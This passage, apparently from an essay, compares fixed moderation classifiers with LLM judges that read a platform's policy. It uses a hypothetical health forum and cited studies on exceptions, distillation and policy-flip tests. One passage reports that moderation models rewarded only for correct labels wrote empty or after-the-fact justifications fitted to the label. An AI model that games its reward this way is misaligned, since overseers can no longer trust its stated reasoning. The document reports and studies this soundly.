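One way around this is to train the machine to predict what human judges would have decided. Nobody then has to state the goal, because past decisions show roughly how people weighed the competing considerations. A classifier trained on annotators' labels works the same way and has the same drawbacks. It reproduces any bias that most of the annotators share, and it has few examples of rare exceptions to learn from. If it replaces the people whose decisions it learned from, there may also be few new decisions to update it with.

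*Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, in Law & Liberty, instead predicts that computers will make standards more attractive. It argues that better search and prediction make it easier to find out how a standard will apply, which reduces its main disadvantage compared with a rule. Language models strengthen this argument because they make standards easier to apply as well as to predict. In Kaplow's terms, a judge that reads the policy makes it easier to leave questions open until a case arises.

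### The forum's policy inside a classifier

A fixed classifier is a rule by Kaplow's test of timing. Once the forum has trained it and set a threshold, every post anyone could write already has an answer. Unlike an ordinary rule, though, it has no wording for people to read.

| | When someone settles the answer | What members can read | What decides an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (clause 1) | Before the case | The rule | Its wording, as far as that goes |
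| Standard (clause 4) | During the case | The question, but not the answer | Someone's judgment about that case |
| Fixed classifier | Before the case | Only the policy behind it | Resemblance to the training examples |
| Policy-reading judge | Mostly during the case | The policy, if the forum publishes it | The model's reading of the text |

A policy-reading judge can answer without anyone first deciding how clause 4 applies to similar posts, and the forum can change the answer by changing the clause. Like a classifier, the judge is still a fixed function in a narrow sense, since the same model with the same settings may always give the same answer for a given post and policy.

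Clause 4 changes the most when the forum trains a classifier. Consider a group of posts that the classifier cannot tell apart, and suppose that annotators labelled a share q of them as forbidden. If p is the score that the classifier gives these posts, the usual training method chooses p to minimise the average cross-entropy:

L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

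−q / p + (1 − q) / (1 − p) = 0

which gives p = q. The score is an estimate of how often annotators would label such a post as forbidden. It is not an answer to the question in clause 4, even if every annotator asked that question.

Suppose some posts mention a neighbour with spare inhalers for sale but give no contact details. The annotators consider whether a reader could use the post to buy the medicine, and label 70% of these posts as forbidden. A well-trained classifier gives them all a score of about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.90, the filter allows all of them, even though the annotators labelled most of them forbidden.

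The filter could easily have blocked all of these posts instead. If the forum had asked several annotators to label each post and kept only the majority verdict, and 70% of them had objected to each one, every training label would have been "forbidden" and the score would have approached 1. The policy and the annotators' opinions are the same in both versions, so the difference comes from how the forum combined the labels and where it set the threshold.

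These technical choices work like a burden of proof. A threshold of 0.90 means, roughly, that the forum allows a doubtful post unless nine annotators in ten would forbid it. That may be a good rule for a health forum, but clause 4 doesn't include it, and the people who wrote the clause may not know it exists. An engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.60 to catch more adverts also changes how the forum treats every doubtful case.

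### Learning a standard from decided cases

A defender of classifiers could reply that courts learn standards from examples too. No statute fully defines reasonable driving, but lawyers know roughly what it means because they have read many decisions about drivers, and can apply that knowledge to a situation no court has considered. Hildebrandt (2017) draws a similar parallel in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. Early legal AI treated law as logic, but the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that the life of the law was experience, and machine learning at least works from a kind of experience.

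Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, makes the fullest case that AI systems can learn from law in this way. He writes about making AI behave as people want, not specifically about filters. Nobody can list in advance what an AI system should do in every situation, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen. Legal standards deal with this by giving people a shared understanding that they can extend to new situations. Nay proposes training AI on the data that legal processes produce, so that it can learn to extend that understanding too.

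The reply is partly right. A classifier doesn't have to reduce clause 4 to a crude test such as whether the post includes a price. With enough varied examples, it could learn a boundary close to the one a sensible moderator would draw.

Unlike a court's opinion, a label records a decision without the reasons for it. Suppose every forbidden post about medicine in the training set includes both a price and a way to contact the seller. The labels are equally consistent with a ban on prices, on contact details or on the combination. A classifier that relies on prices would miss a post that says "message me and we'll agree something". A court would explain that the contact details mattered because they let the reader buy the medicine, and that one sentence would rule out the interpretation based on prices.

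Nay proposes that AI learn from statutory interpretation and legal reasoning as well as from outcomes. His argument therefore supports training models on policies and explanations, as deliberative alignment does, more than it supports training a classifier only on labels.

Nay also objects to training AI on people's labels of "ethical" situations, because the labelers have no special authority, whereas a court can decide a legal dispute. The same objection applies to a filter trained on ordinary annotators' labels. The forum can largely address it by having whoever is responsible for the policy settle the cases on which annotators disagree, but this takes time, and those are often the hardest cases.

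Courts also keep learning, because each new decision about an unusual driver becomes material for the next court to consider. A fixed classifier stops learning when its training ends, so what it counts as a sale does not change after that. Of the filters that run without the policy text, CaseLaw works most like a court, because moderators can keep adding decided posts, but it does not use the reasons for their decisions.

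### How a filter differs from a legal system

All of these theories assume institutions that most filters lack, most importantly a court. In Hildebrandt's account of the rule of law, neither the legislature nor the government has the last word on what a law means. A platform typically writes its own policy, builds its own filter and hears the appeals, so a user who thinks the filter has misread the policy usually has to persuade the company that built it. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial exception, although it can review only a tiny share of Meta's decisions. Some laws also require platforms to give users reasons for decisions.

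This makes a mismatch between text and filter more serious than in law in one way, because there is no outside body to correct it. It is less serious in another way, because a person can usually leave a forum more easily than a country, and a blocked post is rarely as harmful as losing health insurance during cancer treatment. Colorado's experience is good evidence of how translation fails, but not of how much harm a typical filter does.

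Fuller's demand for publication also assumes that a law is addressed to the people who have to obey it. The health forum's policy is addressed to its members, who read it to find out what they may post. If the filter enforces something else, the forum has misled them. The constitution for Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier is addressed to the language model that writes the training examples, and few users would consult it before asking a question about chemistry. If the classifier blocks a chemist's harmless question, the chemist has a legitimate complaint, but mainly about the classifier's mistake rather than a broken promise from Anthropic that the chemist had relied on.

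A filter that blocks posts before publication also prevents people from breaking a rule first and justifying it later. A driver taking an injured person to hospital can break the speed limit and explain the emergency to a court afterwards. The Sri Lankan trade union's appeal for medicines was already on Facebook when Meta considered whether removing it would serve the purpose of its rules. If a filter had blocked the appeal, the union would have had to argue for an exception while the hospitals went without the donations.

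## Does a trained classifier keep the policy's exceptions and reasons?

Training a classifier under a policy P is a fitting problem. The developer has training items x₁ to xₙ, each with the label J(xᵢ, P) that a judge or annotator gave it under the policy. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the classifier's average error on those labels as small as possible:

θ* = argmin (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), J(xᵢ, P)), summed over i from 1 to n.

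Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, such as cross-entropy. The policy enters this formula only through the n labels.

### What the labels leave open

If two policies give every training item the same label, every term in the sum is the same under both, so training can't favor either one. On posts where the policies disagree, the classifier's answer often depends on what the model learned earlier. A classifier fine-tuned from a language model already has a lot of information about pharmacies, and it may allow their posts because they look like legitimate business. That would be correct on the health forum, but it doesn't show that the classifier learned clause 3, because the same training labels would lead it to give the same answer for a forum that banned pharmacies too.

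Labels also leave out the reasons for a decision, and training on labels alone does little to teach a model those reasons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained moderation models at Meta that had the policy in the prompt and wrote out their reasoning. When they rewarded only a correct final label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were an empty remark followed by "true" or "false". Models that had first trained on worked examples kept their longer explanations, but these increasingly became plausible justifications written to fit the label. Adding a reward for reasoning that followed the policy helped considerably, but this can't be done with a fixed classifier that outputs only a score, because it produces no reasoning to reward.

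Priority between clauses is also hard to recover when few training posts involve more than one clause. The post about semaglutide and £90 pens combines health education, which clause 2 allows, with what may be an offer to sell, which clause 1 forbids. If no training post combines the two, the labels fit both a policy under which education excuses an offer and one under which it doesn't. Real training sets can have very few such combinations. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Meta's open safety model Llama Guard 3 to label prompts for training much smaller classifiers in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Of the 25,997 prompts it marked unsafe in their main training set, only 13 fell into two categories at once. They conclude that the small models cannot learn from these labels how categories occur together.

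The label "allowed" also doesn't show whether a post is exempt or outside the policy's scope. A pharmacy's advert gets the label because clause 3 exempts pharmacies, and a post about hospital parking gets it because no clause mentions parking. This makes the policy's scope hard to infer from the labels. If someone offers leftover antibiotics for a dog, a moderator with the text can see that the policy doesn't specify whether "prescription medicines" includes veterinary ones, and can ask the policy team. The classifier returns a score, which doesn't show that the policy has a gap.

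Finally, a label doesn't record what made a case doubtful. Even a classifier trained on the judge's probabilities, or on the share of annotators who objected, learns only how much doubt there was. A score of 0.70 might reflect a vague clause, or annotators who couldn't tell whether the seller had a licence. The forum would have to reword the clause in the first case and check the licence in the second.

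### A clause that decides one post in 2,000

Suppose clause 3 changes the correct label of one forum post in 2,000. The probability that a random sample of n posts contains no such case is

(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

which is 61% for a sample of 1,000 and 0.7% for a sample of 10,000. The larger sample will almost certainly contain some of these posts, but on average only five. Labels like this can take a long time to collect. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's expert reviewers, after about two months of preparation, produce a few hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, 10,000 labels would take the forum nearly eight months.

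Five examples may be too few for the classifier to learn clause 3. If annotators mislabel 1% of posts, the training set has about 100 wrong labels, and the classifier may not distinguish a few pharmacy adverts marked "allowed" from those errors. Ignoring clause 3 also has little effect on accuracy, since a classifier that gets every other post right would still agree with the policy 99.95% of the time. On a forum with a million posts, it would wrongly block 500, all of which clause 3 was written to protect.

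An ordinary test would probably not reveal this. A random test set of 2,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no clause 3 cases. To estimate accuracy on that clause to within about ten percentage points, the forum would need around 100 cases, so it would have to label about 200,000 random posts or search for pharmacy adverts.

Developers often make errors on rare categories count for more in training. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did this with a dataset of some 97,000 prompts, in which self-harm was the rarest category, with about 1,300. When they removed the extra weight from one of their smallest models, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of all harmful prompts it caught fell from 49% to 26%. False alarms on harmless prompts also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the model was labeling more prompts safe overall. The effect is large, but the comparison comes from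 one training run.

This remedy is harder to apply to exceptions. Self-harm was more than 25 times as common in that data as clause 3 cases are in the forum example, and it had its own label. A pharmacy's advert is labelled "allowed", like the great majority of posts, so giving extra weight to forbidden posts would make the classifier more likely to block it. The forum could give extra weight to clause 3 cases only if annotators recorded which clause decided each post.

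### Generating examples for each clause

A defender of classifiers can reply that developers can generate examples for each clause, as Anthropic does for each class in its constitution, instead of relying on random samples. The forum could write 500 sample posts in the style of licensed pharmacies and 500 in the style of sellers who only sound like pharmacies, so that clause 3 would no longer be rare in the training data. It could create test cases the same way.

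There is good evidence that generated examples can replace real ones. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, describe a Meta system for finding adverts that misrepresent what they link to. One model summarises the advert and the page behind it, and a second decides whether the two are consistent. To train the second model without any real violations, they had a language model rewrite the summaries of honest adverts to introduce deception. Its F1 for violations was within 0.2% of the F1 they got with the full data. But the second model also has a description of the policy in its input, and the score is an average over misleading adverts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the generated examples taught the model each exception.

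BARRED, Mazza and Levi's method for training classifiers on a custom policy, is more systematic. A language model lists the ways cases under a rule can vary, writes specific situations for each, and then generates cases near the rule's boundary. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on one human-labelled test from 52% to 96%. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, which developed the method, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

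Their results also show that accuracy rose as the list of situations grew, quickly at first and then more slowly. This is encouraging for a clause whose typical cases are easy to imagine, but it doesn't help with a case that the policy's writers didn't foresee and the generator didn't produce. Meta's 2022 rules had no exception for donated medicines, so a generator working through them clause by clause would have had none to illustrate. If it also had the rules' stated aim, it might have produced an example about a hospital shortage, which is a good reason to include the policy's reasons when generating data. BARRED produces a reason for each label, but Mazza and Levi don't use these reasons in training.

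A generator can also produce a difficult case and then discard it. BARRED keeps an example only if two model judges agree with its proposed label, and otherwise rewrites it. One rule concerned customers who repeat or rephrase the same message. In a generated conversation, a customer asked whether adding selections to a bet would increase the payout, and then whether it would decrease the payout. The judges couldn't agree on whether this was a repetition, so the generator replaced the conversation with one that avoided the problem. The discarded version would have taught a classifier more about what "rephrase" means, if someone with authority over the rule had labeled it.

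The check on labels is still necessary. Without it, accuracy on one human-labelled test fell from 85% to 58%. An organisation could keep both accurate labels and difficult cases by sending disputed cases to its policy team, though this would take some human work.

Mazza and Levi also had trouble finding enough real cases to test rare rules. They took two of their tasks from a benchmark with 278 rules and required at least 20 labelled conversations per rule, including some violations. Only two rules qualified, and even those needed more cases. Their evidence that generated examples work therefore comes from single rules with plenty of test cases, where a classifier has the least difficulty.

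### What annotators are asked

The labels depend on the question annotators answer, no matter how a developer chooses the examples. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented policies: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each policy prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

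The researchers collected 2,000 items for each rule. For every item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule said whether each of its three features was present. If a person found at least one, the researchers counted that person's answer as a violation. Another 20 people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Since the rule depended only on the three features, both methods should have given the same result.

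Asking people factual questions usually produced more violations than asking them whether a rule had been broken. The share of people who found a violation differed between the two methods by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 63% of the meals that people found hardest to agree on. Telling the people who answered factual questions what the judgment was for, such as whether a meal was wholesome, didn't remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether someone has broken a rule, perhaps because a mistake could hurt that person.

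Models trained on the factual labels reproduced the harsher standard and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half the data. For the comments, using labels from people who had seen the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

The rules were simple and the participants were online workers with no stake in the outcome, so the size of the effect may differ for trained moderators. The result is still a good reason to be wary of filters that detect features and then apply the rule in a few lines of code, as Bluesky's does. A high threshold can restore some of the leniency on average, but it treats all images with the same score alike. A judge that reads the policy when labeling training data at least answers the right question, which is whether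 the content breaks the policy, but the experiment didn't test whether language models show the same difference.

### How closely a student copies its teacher

Even with plenty of labels that answer the right question, the classifier may not match the judge that produced them. The best-known study of this gap, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), predates language-model judges. It tested image classifiers (students) trained to reproduce the outputs of other classifiers (teachers), and measured how often both chose the same class. The students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, not only its labels.

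With small networks and handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed more than 99% of the time. On a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, the best student trained to copy a group of five networks agreed with the group on 86% of new images. When teacher and student were single networks of the same design, they agreed less than 80% of the time.

The students often disagreed with the teacher even on the images they had trained on, and additional data helped only slightly, so underdetermination was not the main cause. In one experiment, agreement on the training images was 79% after a normal training run and 83% after one nearly 17 times as long. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights, but training didn't find this solution unless the student started close to those weights. A developer who covers every clause with examples may therefore still get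 a classifier that disagrees with the judge.

The exact percentages are a poor guide to moderation filters, which usually choose between two labels and often start from a pretrained language model. Two such filters will often agree simply because most posts are easy to classify. Stanton and colleagues found a similar effect with their photographs, where students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. A high overall agreement rate may therefore show only that both models get the easy cases right, not that the classifier learned how this judge treats the hard ones.

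Later work supports the general finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again measured student-teacher agreement below 100% in every setting, across a range of datasets and training-set sizes. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between a student's performance and how often it agrees with its teacher. This can help a developer who wants accuracy, because the student may avoid some of the teacher's mistakes. But the weak relation means that a good benchmark score is not evidence that the classifier applies the policy as the judge did.

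The errors also tend to concentrate in particular kinds of cases. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers shrunk by removing weights. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Eighty-five people then examined images from the test. About 44% of the images on which the full and shrunken models disagreed required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. This is only an analogy, because removing weights is not the same as training a new classifier. But a policy exception also typically depends on a fine distinction, such as the one between a licensed pharmacy and a pharmacist's acquaintance.

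### Recent evidence on rare cases

No published study appears to report, for each policy clause, how often a moderation classifier agrees with the judge that read the policy and labelled its training data. The closest evidence from 2026 gives results by category, and most of it comes from outside moderation.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) work at Softplan, a Brazilian company whose software uses a large language model to sort court documents into 28 types. For *Narrow Decision Models*, they trained two much smaller models on the large model's labels and compared all three on 9,092 new documents. One small model has a description of each type in its input. The other is a simple fixed classifier based on word frequencies.

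| | Small model with descriptions | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the large model | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| F1 on the three most common types | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average F1 on the eleven types with 1 to 50 test documents | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The simpler model does about half as well as the other on the rare types, but their overall agreement differs by one point, so an operator who compared only overall agreement might reasonably choose the simpler one. The descriptions may not explain the gap on rare types, because the model that used them also started from a pretrained language model and the simpler one did not. A fixed classifier with the same pretraining might close much of the gap. The figures also come from a single run.

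*SHIELD* (2026) compares a small model for finding personal details in clinical notes with the large language model that labelled its training data. The small model found fewer details in nearly every category. Its recall for web addresses was 15 points lower, but the test data had only 82 of them, too few to rule out chance. Policy clauses that rarely apply pose the same problem, because the test data may contain too few examples to confirm even a large loss.

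A small model can score higher than its teacher by ignoring the rare class. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a small model trained to label the urgency of articles scored 72.4%, compared with 67.7% for its teacher. But it labelled most articles "evergreen", and giving every article that label would have scored about 74%. The test included only six breaking stories, and none of the models detected them reliably. When the task was to label an article's tone, the trained model scored 34%, while the same base model scored 75% with two or three examples in its prompt. Some distinctions are apparently easier to convey in a prompt than through training, at least for a model of this size.

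*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) isolates a single clause in a safety policy. The study had GPT-5-Nano apply a written policy to two public datasets and compared its labels with those of three existing safety classifiers. Overall agreement ranged from 79% to 93%. Under an added clause, an assistant violates the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had never trained on such a rule. On one dataset, the share of violations they caught was about 12 percentage points lower for this clause than for the clauses they had trained on. The third classifier had trained on the rule and caught 91% of the violations.

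These classifiers had not learned from GPT-5-Nano's labels, so the 12 points measure the effect of leaving a clause out of training, not the loss from distillation. Even that effect was moderate, presumably because many answers that break the added clause resemble other violations. A classifier might do worse if the missing clause were an exception, since the posts an exception protects resemble violations but have the opposite label.

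Sandoval and Topcu also found that when the classifiers misjudged a case, their activations often still contained the information needed to correct it. They trained small probes on each classifier's activations, using examples labelled under the full policy, to detect and reverse probable mistakes. On the same dataset, this brought recall on the added clause to within 1.8 points of recall on the other clauses, without changing the classifier. The probes needed labelled examples of the clause, so an organisation can make this repair only after it notices which clause its classifier is missing.

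## Does a model that is given the policy follow it?

A language model learns a good deal in training about what most people consider harmful. Where a platform's policy agrees with those views, the model can return the right label without using the policy text. A judge J(x, P) may then behave much like a fixed classifier f(x), and the operator pays to process the policy at every decision for little benefit.

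Suppose the health forum's judge blocks the post offering 28 amoxicillin capsules for £15. It may have applied clause 1, or it may block anything that looks like a drug deal. The forum can find out with a policy flip, which changes the policy and keeps the content the same. It deletes clause 1 and runs the judge on the post again. Nothing in the policy forbids the sale any more, so the correct label is now "allow", and a judge that still blocks the post is not following the text. (The forum should delete clause 4 too, because a reader could infer the ban from a question about whether the post lets someone buy the medicine.)

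The forum should also test what happens when it adds a rule, because a judge that leans towards "allow" could pass every deletion test and still fail to apply a new ban. For example, if the forum bans discussing vitamins, the judge should start to block a harmless post about vitamin D.

A respectable score on unfamiliar policies is weak evidence that a model follows them. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in a different *AdaGuard* paper from the one by Feng and colleagues, tested safety models on policies for 20 kinds of content that they had kept out of their own model's training. Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters, had an F1 of 88.8%. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which learned fixed lists of harms in training, still reached 77.5% and 73.7%, presumably because the new policies forbade much of what safety models usually block.

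### Removing the rule that the content breaks

*LPG*, the paper on compressed reasoning, includes a flip test of this kind. The researchers took content that broke one or more rules and removed only those rules from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply supplied policies, switched correctly in only 36%.

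DynaGuard does respond to having a policy. When the researchers removed every rule, all three models called nearly everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard seems to need some rules before it blocks anything, but once it has them, it often blocks content that none of them forbids. Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate how well it follows the policy, because the right answer after a removal is always "safe" and this model gives that answer too often, with an F1 of only 26.9% under the full policy.

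The researchers also put the rules in a different order, which should not affect the verdicts. DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points without reasoning and gained 0.4 with it, and another safety model, GuardReasoner-3B, gained 6.4. Even a gain is a problem, because it means that verdicts depended on the order.

*LPG* concludes that specialised training weakened an ability that general models keep. That is plausible, but DynaGuard was the only specialised model in both tests, and it is twice the size of the general model it was compared with. Although *LPG*'s own model was trained on varied rule lists, its F1 was only 58.8% on a test set that includes reordered lists and removed rules, about two points above DynaGuard's.

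### The same image under two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger flip test for images, called PolicyShiftBench. It has 265 images and 2,000 test items, so each image appears under seven or eight combinations of policies. The policies cover seven kinds of risk, such as nudity and regulated goods, in settings that range from strict family protection to medical education. Each prompt contains one policy for each kind of risk, and the correct label is "unsafe" if any of the seven blocks the image. All but three images are safe under some combinations and unsafe under others.

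The main measure is a paired score. For each image and kind of risk, the researchers take every pair of items whose correct labels differ, and give credit only if the model gets both right. If group g (one image and one kind of risk) has N_g such pairs and the model gets both answers right in C_g of them, then

paired score = average of C_g / N_g over all groups.

A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both items in a pair. It gets exactly one right, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%, but its paired score is zero. Tossing a coin for each answer would give a paired score of about 25%.

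| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never gets both halves of a pair right. An operator who compared only F1 could easily choose it and end up with a filter that hardly responds to policy changes. Even the two best general models fail on about half of the pairs.

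PolicyShiftGuard-7B is the researchers' own model, and they trained it for this task. Part of the training used pairs of prompts with the same image, one under a policy that blocks it and one under a policy that allows it. Let s be the model's score for the answer "unsafe". For each pair, training adds the penalty

max(0, m − [s(x, P_block) − s(x, P_allow)]).

The penalty disappears only when the score under the blocking policy is higher than the score under the other policy by at least the margin m. The image is the same under both policies, so the model can't reduce the penalty by recognising the image and has to use the policy. Without the penalty, the model's average F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, even with the same extra data.

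The training carried over only partly to new policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's F1 was 86.8% on policies from the family it had trained on, but 67.0% on new ones. The new policies were not harder in general, since Gemini 3 Flash's F1 rose from 67.0% to 74.2% and human accuracy rose from 88% to 90%. PolicyShiftGuard's paired score fell much less than its F1, from 73.8% to 70.4%. It seems to have learned to respond to a change in the rules better than it learned to apply new rules correctly. An operator with an unusual policy might still do better with the general model.

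Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, labelled 62 pairs of nearly identical images under five deliberately strange policies. The most permissive forbids none of the images, and the strictest forbids 59%, including a photograph of a couple embracing. A model can't do well on this benchmark by relying on common sense. Piao and colleagues found that models trained under one safety policy overfitted to it and lost some of their general ability to follow instructions. When Song and colleagues ran the same benchmark, Llama Guard 4 scored 30.1% and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7%.

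CoPE, a text model with 9 billion parameters, is also trained on contradictory labels. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call this method Contradictory Example Training, and intend it to teach the model to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. They report that CoPE matches or exceeds the accuracy of much larger general models in seven areas of harm. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company behind the model, so a flip test by outside researchers would be useful.

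Written reasoning is a less dependable remedy. It helped Qwen3-4B in *LPG*'s test and raised the paired score of the general model Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8% on PolicyShiftBench. But when Song and colleagues trained their 7B model to reason before answering, its F1 was 12.3 points lower than with direct answers. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.7% at low reasoning effort but 77.7% at high effort, which took almost eight times as long. The longer reasoning may have led to worse judgments, or only to more answers that were unfinished or in the wrong format.

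An important limit of PolicyShiftBench is that it can only test policies that reduce to a fixed combination of facts. To produce the correct labels, Song and colleagues had three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy's rule to the majority answer. This makes every label easy to check. The health forum could test its exemption for licensed pharmacies this way, but not clause 4, because deciding whether a reader could buy the medicine through a post takes judgment that no fixed list of facts can replace.

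This matters less for everyday moderation than it might seem. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms generally write frontline reviewers' policies as black-and-white codes, because those reviewers mostly aren't allowed to use discretion. A high paired score is good evidence that a model can apply such a code, but little evidence of whether it would have left up the Sri Lankan union's appeal for medicines, where the policy's wording and purpose supported opposite decisions.

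### The same rules in other words

A judge that follows the policy should change its verdict when the rules change and keep it when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both on records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote a safety policy in several ways, and three annotators had to agree that each version preserved features such as scope, exceptions and burden of proof. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same risks.

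Models can give different answers when they receive exactly the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured this first and subtracted it:

excess changes = changes after rewording − changes on a plain rerun.

The rewording that caused the most trouble moved the exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front. The third column of the table gives the excess for that change alone.

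| Judge | Changes on a plain rerun | Excess after moving the exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last column shows that the judges clearly use the policy text. Of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became more lenient, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". But DeepSeek changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku for the same relaxation, so at least one of them must have changed too many or too few.

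The third column matters because a main reason for keeping the text is to keep its exceptions. Moving the exceptions without changing their meaning changed about 7% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, ten times as many as a plain rerun did. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, including ordinary variation between runs. An operator who tidies a policy's layout should therefore test it again, even if no rule has changed.

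GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the study, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on a plain rerun. Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewordings of clear cases. That rating seems harsh, because these changes are probably the model's usual inconsistency and not a reaction to the wording. Inconsistency is still a drawback compared with a fixed classifier, but an operator can reduce it by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict.

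The main experiment used one standard policy, much shorter than Meta's. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most sensitive. Operators therefore can't rely on a published ranking and have to run the test on their own policy text.

### A platform's whole policy

Majumdar and colleagues come closest to testing judges on the policy of a working platform. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand. A quarter were chosen at random, a quarter had labels from Bluesky's moderation system, a quarter resembled the posts with Bluesky labels but had none themselves, and a quarter came from verified organisations and were expected to be safe.

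When given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed clauses roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons behind the rules also helped some models, though less consistently. These results suggest that models use exceptions when they have them, but they are weaker evidence than a flip test because a long policy might simply make a model more reluctant to flag anything.

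On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only about 27 of these 1,000 posts were harmful, so missing one lowers recall by about four percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The comparison also doesn't show that reading a policy works better than training on it, because Bluesky's system combines Hive's image classifier with human moderators and wasn't trained on the text that the researchers gave the models.

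The researchers then replaced the detailed policy with past decisions, giving the models ten typical posts for each label and ten safe ones. Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the full policy (0.59), so for common kinds of violation, examples can apparently convey much the same information as clauses. But including the examples in every prompt made the open model Gemma 4 run more than six times slower, mainly because of the extra images.

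Choosing the moderated posts most similar to the one under review worked worse, because models then flagged too much. The similar posts all carried labels from Bluesky's system, so the model had no closely matching post that moderators had allowed. This doesn't show that systems that decide by precedent, such as CaseLaw, work badly, because a good set of precedents needs to include both allowed and violating posts.

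Giving a policy to a model trained on a fixed set of categories does not make it good at applying that policy. Llama Guard 4 again did badly. On the random posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and only 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it came from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. These figures depend on very few harmful posts, but the result was similar on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which were harmful. On those, Llama Guard scored 0.73 with Bluesky's policy and Scout scored 0.92.

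Training a model to accept changing policies doesn't guarantee that it will follow them either. Shieldstral, a recent safety model designed for this, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general Mistral model it came from. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models applied supplied policies better than the models they came from, so the details of the training evidently matter a lot.

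Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models to cite the parts of the policy that supported each decision on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Of the 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. This does not prove that the models ignored half the policy, because many of the rules state general principles, others may not have applied to any post in the sample, and a citation written on request may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. An operator could test whether an uncited rule affects verdicts by deleting it and checking whether any change. If none do, either the rule has no effect or the test posts never raised it, and only new test posts can show which.

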